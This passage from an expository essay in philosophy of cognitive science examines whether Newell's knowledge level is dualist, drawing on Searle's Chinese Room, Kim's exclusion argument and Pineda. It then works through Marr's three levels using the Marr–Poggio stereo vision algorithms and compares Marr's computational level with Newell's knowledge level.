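The test's result depends on the system as well as on the person describing it, as Newell wanted. The test also compares the description with a simpler rival, as Dennett recommended for the lectern. But more than one description may pass. Two dispatchers could both predict that the courier will take the bus during the strike, one because she thinks the courier wants the cheapest way left and the other because she thinks the courier wants the quickest. If the cheapest way is always also the quickest, nothing the courier does will show which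 dispatcher is right.

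## Why the knowledge level has been called dualist

Newell used knowledge to predict what physical bodies do, but he said that no physical structure is the knowledge. This combination resembles dualism, the view that mind and matter are fundamentally different. Critics have called Newell's work, or the kind of AI he helped found, dualist, but they don't all mean the same thing by the word, and some were not writing about the knowledge level.

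### Three kinds of dualism

Substance dualism is the view that a mind is a different kind of thing from a body. The French philosopher René Descartes held that minds think and, unlike bodies, take up no space, and that a mind could exist without a body. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how such a mind could move a body, and he never gave an answer that satisfied her.

Property dualists believe in only one kind of thing, but they think some physical things have mental properties beyond their physical ones. Conscious experience is the usual example. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour vision while living in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn for the first time what red looks like. A property dualist concludes that the physical facts were incomplete.

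Methodological dualism is the practice of studying the mind without regard to the material that supports it, while making no claim about whether the mind is anything more than that material. Similarly, an economist can study prices without asking which metals the coins contain, and without believing that money is immaterial.

### Features that invite the word

In the conclusion of his address, Newell wrote that "Knowledge remains forever abstract and can never be actually in hand". Descartes could have written something similar about the mind, but Newell's reason was that knowledge takes both data structures and the processes that use them, so nobody can point to one item and call it the knowledge. The same is true of abilities in general. For example, a car's ability to climb a steep hill depends on its engine, gears and tyres working together. No part of the car is the ability, but the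 ability doesn't depend on anything non-physical.

The knowledge level also has its own law, the principle of rationality. Every systems level has its own laws, and using one, such as Ohm's law, doesn't commit anyone to dualism. The principle of rationality is different because an observer uses it to work out what the agent *should* do. A courier can make a mistake by boarding the wrong tram, but an electric current can't make mistakes. Philosophers call this feature normativity, and it is hard to find anything like it in physics.

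Finally, knowledge doesn't depend on any particular machine. A courier and a delivery program can know the same timetable, although she has a brain and the program runs on silicon. This is the least distinctive feature of the knowledge level, though critics have emphasized it most. Newell's logic level is also independent of any particular material, since logic gates can work with electricity or with fluids.

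### Searle and the Chinese Room

The best-known charge of dualism comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and that its program explains human thinking. He had no objection to "weak" AI, which uses computers as tools for testing ideas about the mind. The article came out in September 1980, a month after Newell gave his address and before the address appeared in print, so it was not aimed at the knowledge level.

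Searle argued that strong AI makes sense only if the brain doesn't matter to the mind. The same program can run on many kinds of hardware, so anyone who identifies the mind with a program separates it from the brain's particular chemistry. Searle considered this a form of dualism because it leaves the mind with no essential connection to the actual properties of the brain, though he acknowledged that, unlike Descartes's dualism, it doesn't require a second substance. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* later cites a common slogan for the view, that the mind is related to the brain as a program is to its hardware.

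Searle's argument against strong AI is a thought experiment now known as the Chinese Room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He follows rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes and choosing which characters to hand back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions about the story. They call the rules the program, and the characters he hands back the answers.

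The set-up is based on a real program by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about stories by drawing on stored information about situations such as eating in a restaurant. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people say no, although this isn't in the story, and Schank's program could answer such questions too. Searle supposes that his own answers in Chinese become as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, although he has everything a computer running the program would have. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that a machine that understands must have causal powers equal to the brain's.

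Many AI researchers answered that Searle is only one part of the system and that the whole system understands Chinese. This is called the systems reply, and it fits Newell's scheme well, because Newell identified the agent with the complete symbol system. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and characters and do all the steps in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

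This response is not conclusive, because a part of someone can do things that the person can't. For example, a person's visual system estimates distances by comparing the two eyes' images, even if the person knows no geometry. But this example doesn't show that the system in Searle's head *understands* anything, and Searle complained that supporters of the systems reply simply assumed it did.

Newell's definition of knowledge avoids much of this dispute. An observer who knows the story and how restaurants work can predict the answers that will come out of the room, so in Newell's sense the system knows those things. Searle could accept this and add that people also say an automatic door "knows" when to open, which he considered only a metaphor. But Newell's 1980 definition doesn't establish the bolder claim that Searle was arguing against. Searle cites Newell and Simon as having written in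 1963 that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, its effects on other states, and the behaviour it leads to. They answer the charge of dualism by saying that a mental state doesn't depend on any particular material but still needs some material. A program, for example, can run on many different machines but always needs one, and each of its steps is a physical event in that machine. If being free to change the material were enough for dualism, an engineer who designed a logic gate before choosing between electricity and fluid would be a dualist about logic gates.

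Searle thought minds are unlike gates in this respect. He compared thinking to biological processes such as producing milk. A computer simulation of a cow doesn't produce milk, however accurate it is, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of a brain to produce thoughts.

So the disagreement is partly about whether knowing something is more like producing milk or more like adding. A computer simulating a cow produces no milk, but one simulating someone adding 5 and 3 does get 8. Knowledge in Newell's sense is more like adding. If a delivery program receives a report that a bridge is closed and sends the van another way, it has actually found another route. Conscious experience may be more like producing milk, so the functionalist reply defends the knowledge level better than it defends strong AI as a whole.

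### A settlement between dualism and mechanism

*Los orígenes del problema de la articulación de niveles en el cognitivismo* (de la Rubia Guijarro, 2012) describes the dualism of cognitivism as methodological. Cognitivism is the approach in psychology and AI that treats the mind as a machine for manipulating symbols. Cognitivists study knowledge separately from the brains or computers that hold it, without claiming that it needs a substance of its own.

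Following the psychologist José García-Albea, he describes cognitivism as the result of a negotiation between dualists and mechanists. The dualists give up the separate mental substance and anything supernatural, while the mechanists stop demanding that everything be reduced to physics and accept that a machine's operations may have descriptions that aren't physical. This settlement let psychologists explain behaviour by people's beliefs and desires again, after the behaviourists had restricted psychology to what could be observed.

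De la Rubia Guijarro argues that the settlement contains a contradiction. He mentions the address only briefly and takes most of his evidence from Newell's earlier work on physical symbol systems and from the Canadian cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, whose level of meaning corresponds to the knowledge level.

One of Pylyshyn's examples is a man who sees an accident and telephones for help. He wouldn't call if he believed he was watching a film crew, even if the scene were physically the same. To explain the call, a psychologist has to mention what the man believes and expects. But the help he expects hasn't arrived and may never arrive, so it can't cause the call. A computer that prints 1, 2, 3, 4 raises a similar puzzle, because its circuits contain no numbers. Pylyshyn's solution was that the man and the computer contain physical codes that stand for the help and the numbers, and that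 these codes cause the behavior.

De la Rubia Guijarro replies with a dilemma. If the codes capture everything the man believes, a description of the codes is enough and psychologists can drop the level of meaning. If psychologists still need that level to explain what he does, the codes haven't captured all of the meaning, and the claim that each level reduces to the one below is false.

The first half of the dilemma is weak because we can still need a level after reducing it to a lower one. A calculator's logic gates account for every sum it produces, but arithmetic is still the easier way to predict the answer.

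He makes a stronger case when he asks how the codes come to mean anything. Newell's symbol systems can link a symbol to another symbol, an expression or an operation, all inside the system. De la Rubia Guijarro quotes Newell's admission that the definition of designation doesn't describe how the word "cat" is related to the animal. He also points out that Hilary Putnam, who had helped to found functionalism, gave it up over the related problem that two people can share a belief although their functional states differ. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who matches each belief with one kind of program state, but Newell didn't propose such a match, since he allowed any combination of structures and processes to carry the same knowledge.

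### Pineda's human knowledge level

Pineda (2024), in *The mode of computing*, separates knowledge from machines more sharply than the other critics do, though he doesn't use the word "dualism". He keeps Newell's levels but redefines the knowledge level as human knowledge, the meanings that people give to a machine's symbols. Machines have only the symbol level and everything below it.

Pineda's argument starts from the claim that computation requires interpretation. The marks 111 mean three to someone counting strokes, seven to someone reading binary, and one hundred and eleven to someone reading decimal. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer that held numbers as the positions of gears. A person had to read those positions, just as a person reads the hands of a clock, which doesn't itself understand time. Pineda thinks that modern computers also depend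 on people to interpret them, and that they know and feel no more than a pen or a printing press does.

The example of 111 shows less than Pineda needs. A program that adds 1 to the pattern 111 and gets 1000 is correct if the patterns are binary and wrong if they are decimal, so the way the program uses a pattern rules out some interpretations without anyone's help. It doesn't rule out all of them, because nothing in the addition shows whether the program is counting parcels or streets.

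In a person, the one who computes is also the one who interprets, and Pineda proposes that computing, interpreting and being conscious are three aspects of a single phenomenon. If so, the brain must have a special level, which he calls the mode of natural computing, just below the knowledge level. Nobody has found this level, and Pineda says that if it doesn't exist, scientists should give up the idea that the mind computes. He thinks finding it would amount to solving the "hard problem" of consciousness, the problem of why physical processes come with experience at all.

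Pineda also has to stop a regress. If every representation needed an interpreter, and the interpreter used further representations, those would need an interpreter too. He therefore supposes that the representations in a person's mind need no further interpretation. But if some physical systems can contain such representations, a critic can ask why only brains can. Pineda's answer depends on the mode of natural computing, which is still undiscovered.

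Newell did not give people this special place. His observer, like the agent, has only a symbol system, so a computer could be the observer. He also did not mention consciousness when he defined knowledge. Pineda infers from Newell and Simon's work that computers could be conscious, then rejects that conclusion. But his inference depends on his own view that interpreting and being conscious go together.

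In a further argument, about agency, Pineda says that a program's decisions are predetermined and so aren't real decisions. He measures how open an agent's choices are by entropy, the average number of bits needed to report which message it has sent. The entropy is two bits if the agent sends one of four equally likely messages and zero if it always sends the same one. He says it is zero for all machines. But a courier who takes the tram every day is just as predictable, and she still knows the timetable. Newell's principle requires an agent to select actions that it knows will lead to its goals, not that it could have done something else.

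### Did Newell say that knowledge is irreducible?

Pineda reports that, according to Newell's 1982 paper, the knowledge level emerges from the symbol level but is not reducible to it. Pineda had already said this in a 2019 preprint, *The Mode of Computing*. If the report were accurate, it would bring Newell much closer to dualism, because many property dualists believe in a level that depends on matter but does not reduce to it.

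Newell's printed address contradicts the charge of dualism. He wrote that knowledge "can also be reduced to symbol systems", and that the parts and medium of the knowledge level can be defined in terms of symbol systems, as with any other level. In his conclusion he described a representation as the reduction of knowledge to the level below. He didn't describe the knowledge level as emerging from symbols.

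Other passages give Pineda's reading some support. Newell said that no structure at the symbol level can represent knowledge. He also said that nothing fills the role of knowledge directly, and that symbol systems fill it "only indirectly and approximately". The second statement matters more, because Newell required a level's own definition and its reduction to agree. He expected a mismatch at the knowledge level, because under logical closure a chess program counts as knowing about forced wins that its symbol system will miss.

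Radical incompleteness does not help Pineda. Newell claimed that some behaviour can be described in terms of symbols but not in terms of knowledge. To argue that knowledge is irreducible, one would instead need to find something about knowledge that no account of the symbols could explain.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "reducible". Bakker and den Dulk (1999) compare two cases in *Causal Relationships and Relationships between Levels*. A gas translates fairly directly into a large number of molecules that interact in a certain way. Life doesn't translate so neatly into atoms, because living things contain the same atoms as everything else and no single arrangement of them corresponds to being alive. Still, a living thing consists only of its atoms and the way they work together. Newell's knowledge is irreducible in the way that life is, if "reducible" means that each item has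 a neat counterpart one level down. But Newell said that knowledge is reducible in the sense that symbol systems account for the knowledge an agent has. Pineda calls his version a reinterpretation, and it is best understood as his own proposal.

### What is left for knowledge to cause

Suppose the van's program learns that a bridge is closed and takes another road. The program, its stored data and its inputs already determine which way the van turns, so it isn't obvious what the knowledge contributes. This problem is close to Elisabeth's question to Descartes, but it arises even if there is only one substance.

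The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1934–2019) developed this worry into what philosophers call the exclusion argument. Applied to a courier who boards a bus because she knows that the trams are on strike, it has these steps:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movements of her legs have one in her nerves and muscles.
2. An event with one sufficient cause doesn't have a second, separate one, except in rare cases such as two bullets that hit a target at the same instant.
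3. Her everyday actions are not a long series of such coincidences.
4. So if her knowledge is something separate from the physical events in her body, it doesn't cause her movements.

Kim directed the argument at philosophers who think that mental properties depend on physical ones without reducing to them. His own solution was to define a mental state by its causal role and then find the physical state that plays that role. The mental state then has exactly the causal powers of that physical state. This approach fits Newell's account, since he wrote that he was characterising knowledge entirely by what it does. If the van's knowledge of the closure is a record in memory together with the code that uses it, then the knowledge turns the van, because the record and the code do.

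Kim's solution gives causal powers only to knowledge that guides an agent's actions. Newell also included knowledge that could have guided those actions but didn't, such as a chess program's knowledge of a forced win that it hasn't yet worked out. No state of the machine plays the causal role of that knowledge, so it can't cause a move.

Bakker and den Dulk think instead that there is one reality with many descriptions, and that two descriptions of the same thing at the same time can't cause each other. If someone asks why a nerve cell fired, it is correct to answer that neighbouring cells fired first, that the voltage across its membrane passed a threshold, or that an object to which the cell responds came into view. Each answer names an earlier event, and the cause and effect may be described at different levels. It would be a mistake to say that the rapid rise in voltage caused the spike,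 because the rise is the spike. Similarly, they argue, nerve activity doesn't cause a belief, because the two are one event described in two ways. But a decision can cause muscles to contract a moment later, and light on the retina can cause someone to believe that she sees a friend.

If they are right, her knowledge and her brain activity don't compete, and the second step of Kim's argument doesn't apply. But her knowledge might still be a feature of the cause that makes no difference to the effect. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated this problem with a soprano who shatters a glass by singing a word on a high note. The sound of the word breaks the glass, but its meaning plays no part, because any other word at that pitch would have done the same.

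Other philosophers reply by asking which properties make a difference to what happens. Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet triangle, the fact that the triangle is red explains the peck better than the fact that it is scarlet, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. The courier's knowledge passes a similar test. If she hadn't heard about the strike, she would have gone to the tram stop. If she had heard about it from a poster instead of her dispatcher, her brain activity would have been different, but she would still have taken the bus. What she knows therefore explains her choice better than the exact state of her nerve cells does. The meaning of the soprano's word fails this test, because the glass would have broken whatever the word meant.

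Kim could answer that nobody can change what the courier knows without changing her brain, and that her brain causes everything she does. This is true, but it is a problem only for someone who thinks knowledge is an additional cause, and Newell didn't. The argument would also imply that much else causes nothing, including programs, because voltages determine what a computer does just as fully as its program does. Kim replied to a version of this objection that large things have powers their parts lack, as a ten-kilogram table has a mass that none of its parts has. That reply doesn't work here, because Newell's circuit level and symbol level can both describe the same complete machine. Unless programs reduce to circuits, the argument applies to them as much as it does to knowledge.

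### How knowledge can be about the world

The courier's knowledge is about the trams. Philosophers call this relation between a thought and its object intentionality, or aboutness. Newell admitted that the knowledge level assumes intentionality and leaves its explanation to the levels below.

The ordinary computer levels are supposed to explain knowledge-level descriptions, but they are not well placed to do so. Newell defined knowledge entirely in terms of the agent's environment, which includes things like streets and bridges, but the ordinary levels describe only the symbols, bits and voltages inside a computer. For example, a description of a van's memory alone can't show which town's Mill Street its record concerns.

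An explanation therefore has to include how the system is connected to its surroundings. The van's record is about this Mill Street and not another one because somebody surveyed this street to make the map and the van's cameras pick up this street when it arrives. Dretske and others have tried to base complete theories of meaning on such connections, but these theories have trouble explaining mistakes. If a cow on a dark night sometimes triggers the thought "horse", the thought is causally connected to both animals, and the theory has to explain why it is a false thought about a horse and not a true one about a horse-or-cow.

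Searle considered the suggestion of adding cameras and motors to the Chinese Room. He replied that the cameras would only send the man more symbols he wouldn't understand. This is a good objection to the claim that the man would begin to understand, but it is less effective against the claim that the symbols would then be connected with particular things outside the room. The van's map requires only that connection.

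### How far the charge holds

Newell's text does not support a charge of substance dualism. He wrote that what the agent "really has is a symbol system", and that AI is devoted to realising mental functions in physical systems. Nothing in his scheme could survive the destruction of the machine, whereas Descartes thought the mind could survive the death of the body.

There is little reason to call the knowledge level property dualist, because the usual reason for that view is conscious experience, and Newell's theory of knowledge isn't a theory of experience. Knowledge also depends on the agent's surroundings, so a description of the symbols alone is incomplete. This doesn't support dualism either, because the missing parts, the street and the van's connections with it, are physical. The charge is harder to answer when it is based on normativity. Newell explained mistakes as failures of a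 symbol system to do what the principle of rationality requires, but he didn't say why a physical system should be subject to that requirement. A critic could say that this "should" isn't among the system's physical properties. That criticism has some force, but Newell didn't commit himself to dualism by leaving the question unanswered.

The charge of methodological dualism is partly correct. Newell wanted observers to be able to predict what an agent would do without knowing what was inside it, and he defined knowledge to make this possible. But he treated circuits, gates and programs the same way. He also insisted that describing an intelligent system requires the symbol level too, and he later used the speed of nerve cells to constrain theories of the mind.

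## Marr's three levels, worked through in vision

Marr also wanted to study what a brain does separately from what it is made of, although he thought a full explanation needs both. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) gave each level its own questions. The following table applies them to his cash register example.

| Level | Questions | Answers for the cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why is that the right thing to compute? | Addition, because it gives a fair bill |
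| Algorithmic | In what form do the input and output appear, and what procedure turns one into the other? | Decimal numerals, and adding column by column with carrying |
| Implementational | What physical parts carry out the procedure? | Gears or transistors |

In their four-level version of May 1976, Marr and Poggio had separated mechanisms, such as adders and memories, from components, such as transistors and nerve cells. Marr (1976) illustrated this version in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound into pure waves of different frequencies. Mathematicians can define the transform without choosing a way to calculate it. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the fast Fourier transform, which works through a series of steps, while someone with a laser and photographic plates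 will use an optical method that works on the whole input at once. The available mechanisms affect the choice of algorithm, but both algorithms carry out the same computation.

### Why a cash register adds

To explain why a cash register adds prices and doesn't multiply them, Marr listed what customers expect of a bill:

1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with an item costs the same as buying the item.
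2. The order in which the cashier receives the goods doesn't affect the total.
3. Dividing the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately doesn't affect the total.
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing.

Multiplication breaks the first rule, because a 4-euro item bought with nothing else would cost 4 × 0 = 0 euros. The four rules do allow operations other than ordinary addition, although Marr wrote that, by a mathematical theorem, they define addition. For example, a register could start again from zero at 100 euros, as a clock does at midnight, so that items costing 60 and 50 euros come to 10. This register obeys all four rules, including the one about refunds, because taking 60 away from 10 brings it back round to 50.

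Adding the rule that the bill rises by a cent whenever an item's price does would exclude it. By the first rule, an item that costs nothing leaves the rest of the bill unchanged. Raising its price one cent at a time then gives the ordinary sum. Marr's list was therefore incomplete, but his method still works, because the rules justify addition regardless of the numerals and machinery the register uses.

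The lower levels leave room for choice. Even decimal numerals can be added in several ways, and one may be faster while another is less affected by small errors in the data. The same procedure can also run on different hardware, as a child with a pencil may add in the same way as the transistors in a cash register. Marr's more unusual example is a computer that two of his contemporaries built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It used a standard method for playing noughts and crosses without ever losing.

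### The matching problem

The purpose of a cash register is obvious, but vision researchers have to work out what the brain is computing. Marr's most detailed example was stereo vision, which he considered the first psychological process that anyone had understood.

A person who holds up a finger and closes each eye in turn will see the finger jump against the background. The brain estimates depth using disparity, the difference between an object's positions in the two eyes' images. To measure disparity, a system must choose a place on a surface in one image, find the same place in the other image, and compare the two positions. Finding the same place in the other image is the hard part, though it would be easy if someone marked the place by shining a small spot of light on the surface.

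The vision researcher Béla Julesz showed in 1960 how hard it can be to match the images from the two eyes. To make one of his random-dot stereograms, a computer fills a square with random dots, copies it, shifts a patch of the copy slightly sideways, and fills the gap with new random dots. Each image looks like noise on its own, but when each eye sees one of them, the patch appears to float in front of the background or behind it. People can therefore match two images without recognising any object in either.

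They do this even though every dot has many possible matches. If each eye sees a row of four dots, there are 16 possible pairs, and only four are correct. The other 12 are called false targets, and the two rows alone don't show which pairs those are.

### How the physical world narrows the choice

Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, looked for the missing information in two facts about the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time. Matter also holds together in objects, and most surfaces are smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. These facts justify two rules for matching:

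- **Uniqueness.** Each item in an image has at most one disparity.
- **Continuity.** Disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere. It jumps at the edges of objects, but these edges take up only a small part of the image.

The rules apply only to items that correspond to definite places on a surface. When someone looks at a goldfish in a bowl, a single point in the image may contain light from both the fish and the glass, so its brightness doesn't belong to one place. A sharp change in brightness usually comes from just one of the fish, the glass or a reflection, so it has a definite position. Marr and Poggio therefore wanted to match features such as edges rather than raw brightness.

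Marr also had to show that the rules are strong enough to pick out the correct match. Suppose black dots fill a tenth of the positions in each image, and a flat surface covers 1,000 positions. At the correct disparity, all 100 black dots on the surface line up with their partners. At a wrong disparity, black dots line up only by chance, at about 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 positions. Continuity favours a disparity shared by a whole region, and uniqueness allows each dot only one disparity, so the rules select the disparity with 100 matches.

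Marr admitted that this outline skipped some subtleties. The argument also depends on surfaces large enough for the difference in numbers to show. It doesn't apply in a snowstorm, where neighbouring flakes may be at very different distances.

A small mistake in a rule can make an algorithm solve the wrong problem. An algorithm that Parvati Dev published in 1975 in effect allowed only one visible surface in any direction. But someone looking into a shallow lake can see both the water's surface and the bottom. Marr and Poggio's uniqueness rule allows this, because each visible marking is on one or the other. Marr could find the mistake by considering cases like this, without running the program or examining a brain. This is good evidence that the computational level is worth studying in its own right.

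### The 1976 algorithm

Marr and Poggio turned the two rules into a network with a cell for every combination of a position (x, y) and a disparity d. An active cell has the value 1 and represents a match between the two images at that position and disparity. An inactive cell has the value 0. At the start, the cells for all possible matches are active, including the false targets. Every cell then updates its value again and again by the same rule:

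Cₜ₊₁(x, y, d) = σ[ Σ_S Cₜ − ε Σ_O Cₜ + C₀(x, y, d) ]

- **Cₜ(x, y, d)** is the cell's value after t steps, and Cₜ₊₁ is its value one step later.
- **Σ_S Cₜ** is the number of active cells in S, a small disc of neighbours with the same disparity. These cells support the match, which puts the continuity rule into effect.
- **Σ_O Cₜ** is the number of active cells in O, which contains the rival matches along the line of sight from each eye. These cells count against the match, which puts the uniqueness rule into effect.
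- **ε** is the weight of each rival.
- **C₀(x, y, d)** is the cell's starting value. Adding it at every step keeps the original evidence in play and helps the network settle faster.
- **σ** is a threshold function. It gives 1 if the total in the brackets is above the threshold and 0 otherwise.

In their demonstration, Marr and Poggio set ε to 2 and the threshold to 3, with discs five cells across and seven possible disparities. The following table applies these settings to three imaginary cells partway through a run:

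| Cell | Active supporters | Active rivals | Starting value | Total | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match | 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 − 4 + 1 = 7 | 1 |
| False target | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 − 6 + 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Gap between dots | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 − 2 + 0 = 6 | 1 |

The last cell becomes active even though there was no dot at its position, because its neighbours support it. The network fills in gaps this way, and people likewise see a sparse stereogram as a solid surface.

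When half the positions were black, the network found the hidden shape, a stack of squares like a wedding cake, within 14 steps. The same settings worked more slowly when fewer than a tenth were black. At 5 per cent, the network also had to adjust its threshold as it ran. Marr and Poggio called the algorithm cooperative because the cells together settle on a consistent picture, though each responds only to a limited set of others.

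Later engineers have run similar networks on different hardware. *A spiking neural network model of 3D perception* describes one in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses. Its input comes from cameras that report changes in light instead of taking still pictures. The researchers ran it mainly on a desktop computer but also tested it on a custom chip. *Event-based Stereo Depth Estimation* (2024) still includes cooperative networks among the methods for such cameras.

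### A second algorithm for the same problem

The 1976 paper left open whether the brain uses this algorithm. Marr and Poggio (1979), in *A computational theory of human stereo vision*, argued that a rather different approach was needed to explain human vision. The network doesn't explain several findings about how people see. People seem to rely on eye movements, which the network doesn't need. If their eyes stay still, they can combine two images only when the disparity is small, at most about a third of a degree. Some people can also combine the images when one is 15 per cent larger than the other, and a badly blurred image causes little trouble.

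Marr also argued that nerve cells are too slow for human vision to use this algorithm. A cell needs about 50 milliseconds to signal a quantity even roughly, and the network never solved a stereogram in fewer than four steps, which would take 200 milliseconds. He found this argument persuasive but not conclusive.

The new algorithm has five steps:

1. Pass each image through filters of four sizes. The larger filters remove more of the fine detail.
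2. Find the zero-crossings, the points where a filter's output changes sign. They roughly mark edges. The algorithm also records where lines end.
3. Match zero-crossings that change in the same direction, such as from dark to light, over a range of disparities about as wide as the filter.
4. Use the matches from the large filters to turn the eyes, so that finer details come within range of the small filters.
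5. Store the results in the "2½-D sketch", a temporary memory for the distances and orientations of visible surfaces.

The algorithm mostly avoids false targets by searching only a short distance. If a filter's central region has width w, the chance that a second zero-crossing of the same kind lies within w of the first is only about 5 per cent. The simplest version of the algorithm searches up to w/2 in each direction, so it rarely finds two candidates.

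It can also detect when it is searching in the wrong place. Almost every zero-crossing has a match when the surface is within range, but only about 40 per cent do when it is out of range, all by chance. A large filter covers a wide range but gives only a rough disparity, which is used to decide where to search with the next, more precise filter.

Marr's student Eric Grimson programmed the algorithm and tested it on a random-dot stereogram with a shifted central square. After using three filters in turn, the program had mismatched fewer than one point in a thousand, all at the edges of the square. The theory also predicts how the range of disparities over which people can combine the two eyes' images depends on the width of their filters. Researchers measure the filters by testing one eye and the range by testing both, so the prediction could easily have failed. Marr found that it agreed quite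 well with the available measurements.

According to Marr, only the algorithm had changed, not the computational theory. Both algorithms rely on uniqueness and continuity but use them differently. In the 1976 network, rival matches suppress one another. The 1979 algorithm accepts a match if a search from either image finds no other candidate, and it tests continuity by checking that most zero-crossings in a region have matches.

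The two algorithms can therefore give different answers. Oliver Braddick made stereograms in which each dot in one image could match two dots in the other. People see two planes, one behind the other, and the 1979 algorithm also finds both. The 1976 network can't produce that result, because both matches lie on the same line of sight and inhibit each other. The algorithms still share the same assumptions about the world, and both are designed to find the correct match when those assumptions hold. But when Marr wrote that the theory was the same, he can't have meant that they agree on every possible pair of images.

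### What the system computes and why

In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue that Marr's computational level covers both what function a system computes and why it computes that function, which depends on the system's environment. In stereo vision, the system matches features of two images, and uniqueness and continuity are good rules for doing so because of how matter and surfaces behave. Many philosophers and psychologists have left out the why and taken the computational level to be just a description of the ability that needs explaining, or of the mathematical function that the system computes.

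Their own example is a circuit in the brainstem that helps control eye movements. It receives signals for how fast an eye is turning and produces signals for the eye's position. If an eye turns at 100 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second, it moves 5 degrees. Adding up velocity over time to get the change in position is called integration. The circuit integrates its inputs because velocity and position are related this way in the eye. "Environment" here means whatever is outside the circuit, including other parts of the body.

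Bechtel and Shagrir conclude that, for Marr, the visual system's computations mirror relations in the world, although they acknowledge that he never put it that way. The idea fits the eye-movement circuit well but the cash register less well, because the reason for adding prices is what customers consider fair. Their main point, which doesn't depend on mirroring, is that a description of the procedure alone can't explain why the 1976 network usually gives the right depths. Given images of a snowstorm, the network would follow the same procedure and could give wrong depths.

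### Whether the levels can be studied apart

Marr described his levels as "coupled, but only loosely". He thought there was a wide choice at each level and that each raised questions largely separate from those at the other two. Some phenomena belong mainly to one level. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb, for example, comes from the physical workings of the eye. Others involve more than one level. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two positions. Part of the explanation must be a network in the brain with two stable states, but a full explanation must also mention that the drawing fits two three-dimensional shapes equally well.

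The levels are only loosely connected, but they can still influence one another. Marr and Poggio noted that a digital computer has about three connections per component, while the mammalian cortex has between 10 and 10,000. So they expected brains to use algorithms that perform many operations at once, even though these required a lot of computing resources on the computers of the time.

Critics object that if the levels constrain one another, researchers shouldn't study them separately. Poggio came to hold a version of this view. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) recalls that *Vision* treated explanations at different levels as largely independent. He thinks this message was important at the time because it established that the problems a brain solves are worth studying in their own right. He now wants researchers to emphasise the connections between levels.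 He and Werner Reichardt had argued in 1976, based on their work on flies, that scientists must study a nervous system at all levels at once. According to Poggio, this idea almost disappeared when he and Marr developed their own scheme.

The stereo research supports this objection as it applies to discovery. Thinking about surfaces left at least two algorithms open, and researchers needed experiments on people to choose between them. The 1979 theory also relied on other researchers' measurements of the filters in human vision. As Bechtel and Shagrir point out, researchers can even be wrong about what task a system performs, and evidence about its algorithm can lead them to re-examine the environment.

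But the objection doesn't show that the levels give the same explanation. The uniqueness rule is based on the fact that a point on a surface can't be in two places at once. A discovery about nerve cells could show that the brain doesn't use the rule, but it couldn't change that fact.

Bechtel and Shagrir also defend the algorithmic level against philosophers who, in their view, assume that an explanation needs only the details of nerve cells. They answer that connecting the same parts differently can change what they do, and that different parts can do the same thing if they are connected in the same way. Computer models show that two components that inhibit each other can, over a broad range of conditions, act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal becomes much weaker. Biologists found this arrangement in networks of genes, but the explanation of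 the switch doesn't depend on what the two components are. Biologists still have to study a particular pair of genes to find out whether it works this way, because not every pair of components meets the conditions.

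## Whether the knowledge level is Marr's computational level

Newell's knowledge level and Marr's computational level both describe a system without describing how it works. They overlap a good deal, and cognitive scientists often treat them as the same level, but the knowledge level applies more narrowly. It describes agents with knowledge and goals, whereas almost anything that processes information can have a computational theory, including an adder inside a chip.

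### The case for equating them

The knowledge level and the computational level are each at the top of their scheme, and both leave out the machinery, so the same description can fit a brain and a computer. Both also direct attention to the system's surroundings. Newell traced this part of his theory to Herbert Simon's idea that as an organism adapts, its behaviour comes to depend only on its task, which hides its internal structure. Simon's best-known example is an ant crossing a beach, whose path is complicated because the beach is. Marr likewise thought that understanding vision required studying surfaces and light before nerve cells.

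Both levels also define what the levels below must do. Newell wrote that knowledge specifies what a symbol structure should be able to do. Marr held that nobody can devise an algorithm without first knowing exactly what it is supposed to do. As Cooper and Peebles (2015) point out, Marr wanted an account at all three levels but gave priority to the computational one.

Marr and Newell both borrowed from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's competence, which is her knowledge of her language, from her performance, which includes slips and the effects of limited memory. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that Chomsky's competence theory of English syntax was precisely what he meant by a computational theory. Newell called knowledge "a competence-like notion" and, in a footnote, quoted Chomsky's remark that "competence" was a term invented to avoid the problem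 of explaining "knowledge of language".

This is good evidence that the two levels are related, but Marr and Newell took different ideas from Chomsky. Marr took the idea that a problem can be stated separately from the algorithms that solve it, and Newell took that of a potential for action that may never show in behaviour.

Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, finds Newell's levels strikingly similar to Marr's. Yet Varma describes Marr's top level as a mapping from one kind of information to another, and Newell's as presenting thinking as rational, a feature Varma finds missing from Marr's account.

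### What Marr thought of Newell's work

Newell's address does not mention or cite Marr. Marr died before it appeared in print, so he had little chance to reply.

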